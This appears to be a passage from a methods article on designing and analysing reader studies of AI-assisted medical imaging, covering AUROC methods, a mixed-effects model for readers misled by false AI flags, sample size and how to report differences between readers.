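A reader's judgements of the same scan can vary considerably from one reading to the next. In *A VISION Substudy of Reader Agreement on 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET/CT Scan Interpretation*, three readers judged twice, from scans, whether each of 20 patients was eligible for a prostate cancer treatment. Each reader gave the same answer both times for 90% to 95% of the scans, with a kappa between 0.76 and 0.89. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, which used a five-category score, readers' kappa with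 themselves was only 0.58 with AI and 0.57 without it.

Twenty scans are too few to measure one person's consistency. One reader in the eligibility study had a kappa of 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.99. The 24 repeated images in the protocol above would also be too few, so researchers should use them to estimate the average variation within readers, not to grade individuals.

### The standard methods for AUROC

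Multi-reader multi-case methods account for chance in which readers and which cases were selected. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 cases without it.

The Obuchowski–Rockette method starts with one AUROC for each reader in each arm. It models the value for reader $j$ in arm $i$ as

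$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ the effect of the arm, $R_j$ the reader's general skill, $(\tau R)_{ij}$ the reader's own response to the arm, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the error. An unusually easy set of images raises every reader's AUROC, so the errors are correlated. The method estimates this correlation from the data, often with a jackknife, which removes one case at a time and recomputes each AUROC.

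The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method uses the jackknife to give each case a value. If $\hat\theta$ is a reader's AUROC on all $c$ cases and $\hat\theta_{(-k)}$ is the AUROC without case $k$, the value for that case is $c\hat\theta - (c-1)\hat\theta_{(-k)}$. A case that the reader ranked well gets a high value, because removing it lowers the AUROC. An ordinary analysis of variance on these values separates the effects of arm, reader and case.

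The Obuchowski–Rockette and Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz methods are equivalent when run with the same settings. The University of Iowa's *Software Background* recommends Obuchowski–Rockette because its terms describe the AUROCs themselves and are easier to interpret. Both are in current use. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used Obuchowski–Rockette, and *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz.

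Researchers also have to decide how far the result should generalise. Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI. They calculated how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. With five readers, it would need 213 patients for the conclusion to cover other radiologists and other patients, but 126 for it to cover only those five radiologists. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would be too few for the broader conclusion.

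These methods suit the secondary endpoints of a study of low-agreement cases. The primary endpoint is false flags, which AUROC cannot measure because they occur only on images without the disease, and calculating an AUROC requires images with and without it.

### A model for misled readings

A misled reading is a yes-or-no outcome, so a mixed-effects logistic model is a natural choice. "Mixed" means that the model combines fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, with random effects, which vary between readers or cases. The analysis includes only false flags and only readings that were correct at first. For reader $r$ and case $c$, let $p_{rc}$ be the chance that the answer becomes wrong:

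$$\log\frac{p_{rc}}{1-p_{rc}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_{rc} + \beta_2 L_c + \beta_3 M_{rc}L_c + u_r + v_r M_{rc} + w_c.$$

$M_{rc}$ is 1 if the reader saw the AI's answer with a map and 0 if the reader looked again without AI. $L_c$ is 1 for a low-agreement case and 0 for a high-agreement one. The random effects are the reader's general tendency to change a correct answer ($u_r$), the reader's own response to the map ($v_r$), and readers' tendency to change their answers on that case ($w_c$).

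| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta_1$ | Effect of the output and map on high-agreement cases |
| $\beta_2$ | Extra changes of mind on low-agreement cases without AI |
| $\beta_3$ | Extra effect of the output and map on low-agreement cases |

The coefficient $\beta_3$ tests link 2. A large $\beta_2$ alone would mean only that low-agreement images are harder. To separate the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer, researchers can refit the model with the output-only arm as $M_{rc} = 0$. Then $\beta_3$ corresponds to the comparison $D$.

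Logistic coefficients measure changes in odds, which can be larger for one group of cases even when the change in percentage points is larger for the other. In the invented figures used earlier to explain $D$, the output and map raised the misled rate from 4% to 16% on high-agreement cases and from 10% to 30% on low-agreement ones. That is 20 extra errors per 100 readings on low-agreement cases and 12 on high-agreement ones, which supports link 2. But the odds rose 4.6-fold on high-agreement cases and only 3.9-fold on low-agreement ones, so $\beta_3$ would be negative.

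Hospitals need to know how many extra errors to expect, so the main result should be in percentage points. Researchers can use the fitted model to predict the misled rate for each of the four combinations of map and agreement, averaged over readers and cases, and compare the differences. They can calculate a confidence interval by repeating the whole analysis on many random resamples of both the readers and the cases.

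Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a worked example in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*. They asked 32 clinicians to judge the cause of hoarseness from voice recordings and other information, first without AI and again with it one to two weeks later. In 800 pairs of readings, accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points, from 49.8% to 56.8%, with an interval from 1.7 to 13.5 points after resampling both readers and patients. Their logistic model, with random effects for reader and patient, gave an odds ratio of 1.49. Adding a random effect for each pairing of reader and patient raised it to 1.92 with the same data. Odds ratios tend to grow as a model accounts for more sources of variation, which is another reason to report percentage points.

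In 102 of the readings, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. In 24 of these (23.5%), the clinician switched to the AI's answer. For comparison, clinicians changed 5.1% of their correct answers when the AI gave the same answer. That figure probably understates how often clinicians ordinarily change their minds, since people have little reason to revise an answer that has just been confirmed. Hou and colleagues recommend that a future study include a second look without AI.

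The model above should also include a case-specific effect of the map, because a map may be very persuasive on one low-agreement image and have no effect on another. Readers may also differ in how they respond to low agreement. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, generally favour including every random effect that the design can estimate. If the software cannot fit so many, they suggest dropping complex interactions that are probably absent. The case-specific map effect should be among the last effects dropped, because omitting it would make the interval for $\beta_3$ too narrow.

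### A constructed example

In this invented example, 16 readers each read 20 low-agreement and 20 high-agreement cases. The AI output is wrong in every case, and every first answer is correct. The readers are misled in 35% of the low-agreement readings and 25% of the high-agreement ones. For simplicity, the example leaves out the control arm and compares only these two rates.

Each group has 320 readings. If they were all independent, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be

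$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{320} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{320}} = 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 17 points. The researchers would conclude that low agreement marks cases where readers are misled.

Now suppose that readings of the same case have a correlation of 0.2, because some images are more misleading than others. With 16 readers per case, this multiplies the variance by

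$$1 + (16 - 1) \times 0.2 = 4.$$

The standard error doubles to 7.2 points and the interval becomes about −4 to 24, which includes zero. Even a correlation of 0.05 would widen the interval to about 1 to 19.

A few images could produce the whole 10-point difference, which amounts to 32 extra misled readings. If three low-agreement images misled all 16 readers instead of the usual four, they would add 36.

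The table gives the standard error and the chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points for studies of different sizes.

| Cases per group | Readers per case | Readings per group | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 320 | 7.2 points | 28% |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 points | 34% |
| 80 | 4 | 320 | 4.6 points | 59% |
| 80 | 16 | 1,280 | 3.6 points | 79% |

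With 20 cases per group, adding any number of readers would barely reduce the standard error. Judd and colleagues describe this limit in psychology experiments, where researchers often assume that enough participants will make up for a small set of pictures or words. Four times as many cases would halve the standard error. Spreading the original 320 readings over 80 cases would also reduce it a good deal, without taking more of the readers' time.

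Cases matter so much here because agreement varies between cases. Each case belongs to only one group, so a difference between the groups may come from the particular cases in them. Each reader sees both groups, so a reader who is easily misled raises both rates, which has little effect on the difference. Readers add uncertainty only if low agreement affects some of them more than others. If the size of the difference varied between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise from 7.2 to 7.6.

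In the MRI study, by contrast, every patient had both types of scan, so differences between patients partly cancelled out and adding readers helped more. Going from five readers to eight reduced the number of patients needed from 213 to 134.

Testing the interaction takes even more data. If readings are independent and equally variable, the difference between the means of two halves of $N$ readings has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. The interaction is the difference between two such differences, each comparing two quarters of the readings, so its variance is $16\sigma^2/N$. Detecting an interaction as large as the simple difference therefore takes four times as many readings, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. Using the same images with and without AI recovers some of the lost precision because each image's general difficulty cancels, but the map's effect still varies from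 image to image.

The protocol above has 36 false flags in each agreement group. Under this example's assumptions, the standard error of the simple difference would be at least 4.8 points no matter how many readers took part, so this number of false flags suits a pilot better than a final test.

Researchers can use simulation to choose the size of a study. They take the variances from pilot data, generate thousands of artificial studies with a known effect, analyse each one, and count how often the effect is detected. They can repeat this while varying the numbers of readers and cases separately. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* shows that, for AUROC, doubling the number of cases halves the error variance but leaves the variance between readers unchanged.

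### How AI affected 140 radiologists

The reader-specific effect $v_r$ matters because AI assistance affects radiologists differently. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists who gave probabilities for 15 findings on chest radiographs, with and without AI predictions. The data came from an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), which found no average benefit from the predictions.

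Yu and colleagues defined error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability and the average probability given by five experts. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2. The effect of AI on a radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points. For judging whether the radiograph was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6 points.

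Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Skill without AI was not a statistically significant predictor either when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.3 points of extra benefit, but this analysis was faulty. Benefit is unaided error minus aided error, so a radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases looks both less skilled and more helped by AI. A study that asks whether weaker readers are easier to mislead also needs to measure skill on separate cases.

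The AI's accuracy mattered much more than these traits. When its prediction was within 20 points of the experts' average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.4 to 24.3). Predictions that were too high generally did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount, so false flags are a sensible place to look for misled readings. But the researchers did not control which images the AI got wrong, and they warn that the images themselves may explain part of the pattern. The radiologists saw only probabilities, so these results do not show how individuals respond to saliency maps.

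*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) partly revised the earlier conclusion about skill. It used all 227 eligible radiologists from the same experiment and added a measure of calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. A one-standard-deviation difference in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain, which averaged 0.5 points. Neither relationship was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists that Martin drew from a list supplied with the earlier study's code. The calibration result also weakened under other definitions, so it needs confirmation in new data.

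Reviews give more support to experience as a predictor. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that less experienced readers generally gained most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same in several studies, but many of its experience groups contained a single reader. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection on CT, sensitivity rose by 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. The reviewers caution against treating this difference as real, because the senior figure came from one study and definitions of "junior" varied. Experience may well matter for some tasks, but the evidence is too weak for a hospital to use experience to decide who needs protection from wrong advice.

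Differences between radiologists also appear in routine work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists agreed with software that detects blood clots in the lungs on 97% of the scans it cleared and 84% of those it flagged, and that the rate of agreement varied widely between individuals. Some of the flags may have been false, so a radiologist who often disagreed with the software was not necessarily at fault.

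### Reporting individual readers

Chance makes readers look more different than they are. If 16 readers each had a 30% chance of being misled on each of 20 cases, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would still average about 36 percentage points. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, agreement within pairs of readers ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. However, each pair had read between 118 and 4,573 cases together, and agreement varied most among pairs with few cases.

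Yu and colleagues reduced this problem with empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each reader's result towards the group average and pulls harder when the result is less precise. If $\mu_0$ is the average, $\sigma_0^2$ the true variance between readers, $\mu_r$ the reader's observed result and $\sigma_r$ its standard error, the adjusted result is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2\,\mu_r + \sigma_r^2\,\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_r^2}.$$

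Suppose a reader was misled on 9 of 20 cases, or 45%, when the average is 30%. The standard error of the reader's rate is about 10 points. If readers' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, adjusting this reader's rate towards the average gives 33%. The mixed model makes a similar adjustment automatically when it estimates $u_r$ and $v_r$.

A paper should report the estimated standard deviation between readers, then plot the adjusted results with their intervals. It should not rank the readers or divide them into those AI helped and those it harmed, because sorting people by their results guarantees a gap between the groups. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists this way, and the resulting difference of 0.83 points is useful only as a benchmark for what a perfect predictor could achieve.

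Comparing readers' significance levels is another way to mistake noise for a real difference, because one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two effects differ. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI and one with 15 years did not. The researchers suggest that the second was already too good to improve much. That may be true, but two readers are too few to establish it.

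### Images that mislead and images that divide readers

Readers can give the same number of wrong final answers on two images for different reasons. In an invented example, 24 readers are divided equally into three groups: one works without AI, one sees only the classifier's output, and one sees the output with a saliency map.

| Image | Correct at first | Became wrong without AI | Became wrong with output and map |
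|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 of 24 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| B | 13 of 24 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Nearly everyone reads image A correctly until the software wrongly flags it, so the software is misleading them. Readers disagree about image B from the start, and they change their answers about as often without AI as with it. Counting only final errors in the map arm would attribute the errors on both images to the software.

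Repeat readings help explain why readers disagree about image B. If the readers who reported a pneumothorax report it again a month later, they probably apply a different standard from their colleagues, and a clearer definition might resolve the disagreement. If they change their answer, the image is ambiguous even to a single reader.

When few readers see each image, chance can make an ordinary image look like image A. If 10% of correct answers become wrong without any influence from AI, and eight readers see each image, about 19% of images will show at least two such changes, or about seven images in a set of 36. Researchers should therefore apply shrinkage to images as well as readers before choosing examples, and then check whether the most misleading images contain chest drains.

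### Reporting a null result

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the effect is small or that the study could not measure it. In the constructed example, the interval from −4 to 24 points is compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to make the software dangerous, so it would be wrong to conclude that low agreement did not affect readers.

Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the 95% interval and comparing it with the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Once the interval is known, calculating the study's power adds nothing. In the MRI study, the difference in AUROC was 0.044, with an interval from just below 0 to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, these results neither confirm nor exclude an important difference.

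Researchers should choose the smallest important difference before they see the results. If they choose 5 points and the interval for the extra effect on low-agreement cases is −3 to 4, they could write: "On false flags for pneumothorax, the output and map raised the misled rate by 0.5 points more on low-agreement than on high-agreement cases (95% interval −3 to 4). An extra effect of 5 points or more is unlikely for similar readers, images and software." A null result this precise requires many cases. Even for the simple difference in the constructed example, an interval of 5 points either side would take about 160 cases per group.

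An interval can look narrow because the effect is reported for a small change in the predictor. Hou and colleagues' software analysed each patient's recordings repeatedly and showed clinicians how far the analyses agreed. The benefit of AI did not vary noticeably with this agreement. For each rise of 0.1 in agreement, the odds ratio for the benefit changed by a factor of 0.97, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.09. Over a rise of 0.5, the same interval becomes 0.47 to 1.54, so the benefit could still have fallen or risen considerably as agreement increased.

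*Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* is a good example of how to report limited precision. The study had only 29 negative cases for measuring specificity, so one expert's specificity of 65.5% had an interval from 47.3% to 80.1%. The researchers report how wide such intervals are and state that results this imprecise are not evidence against small differences.
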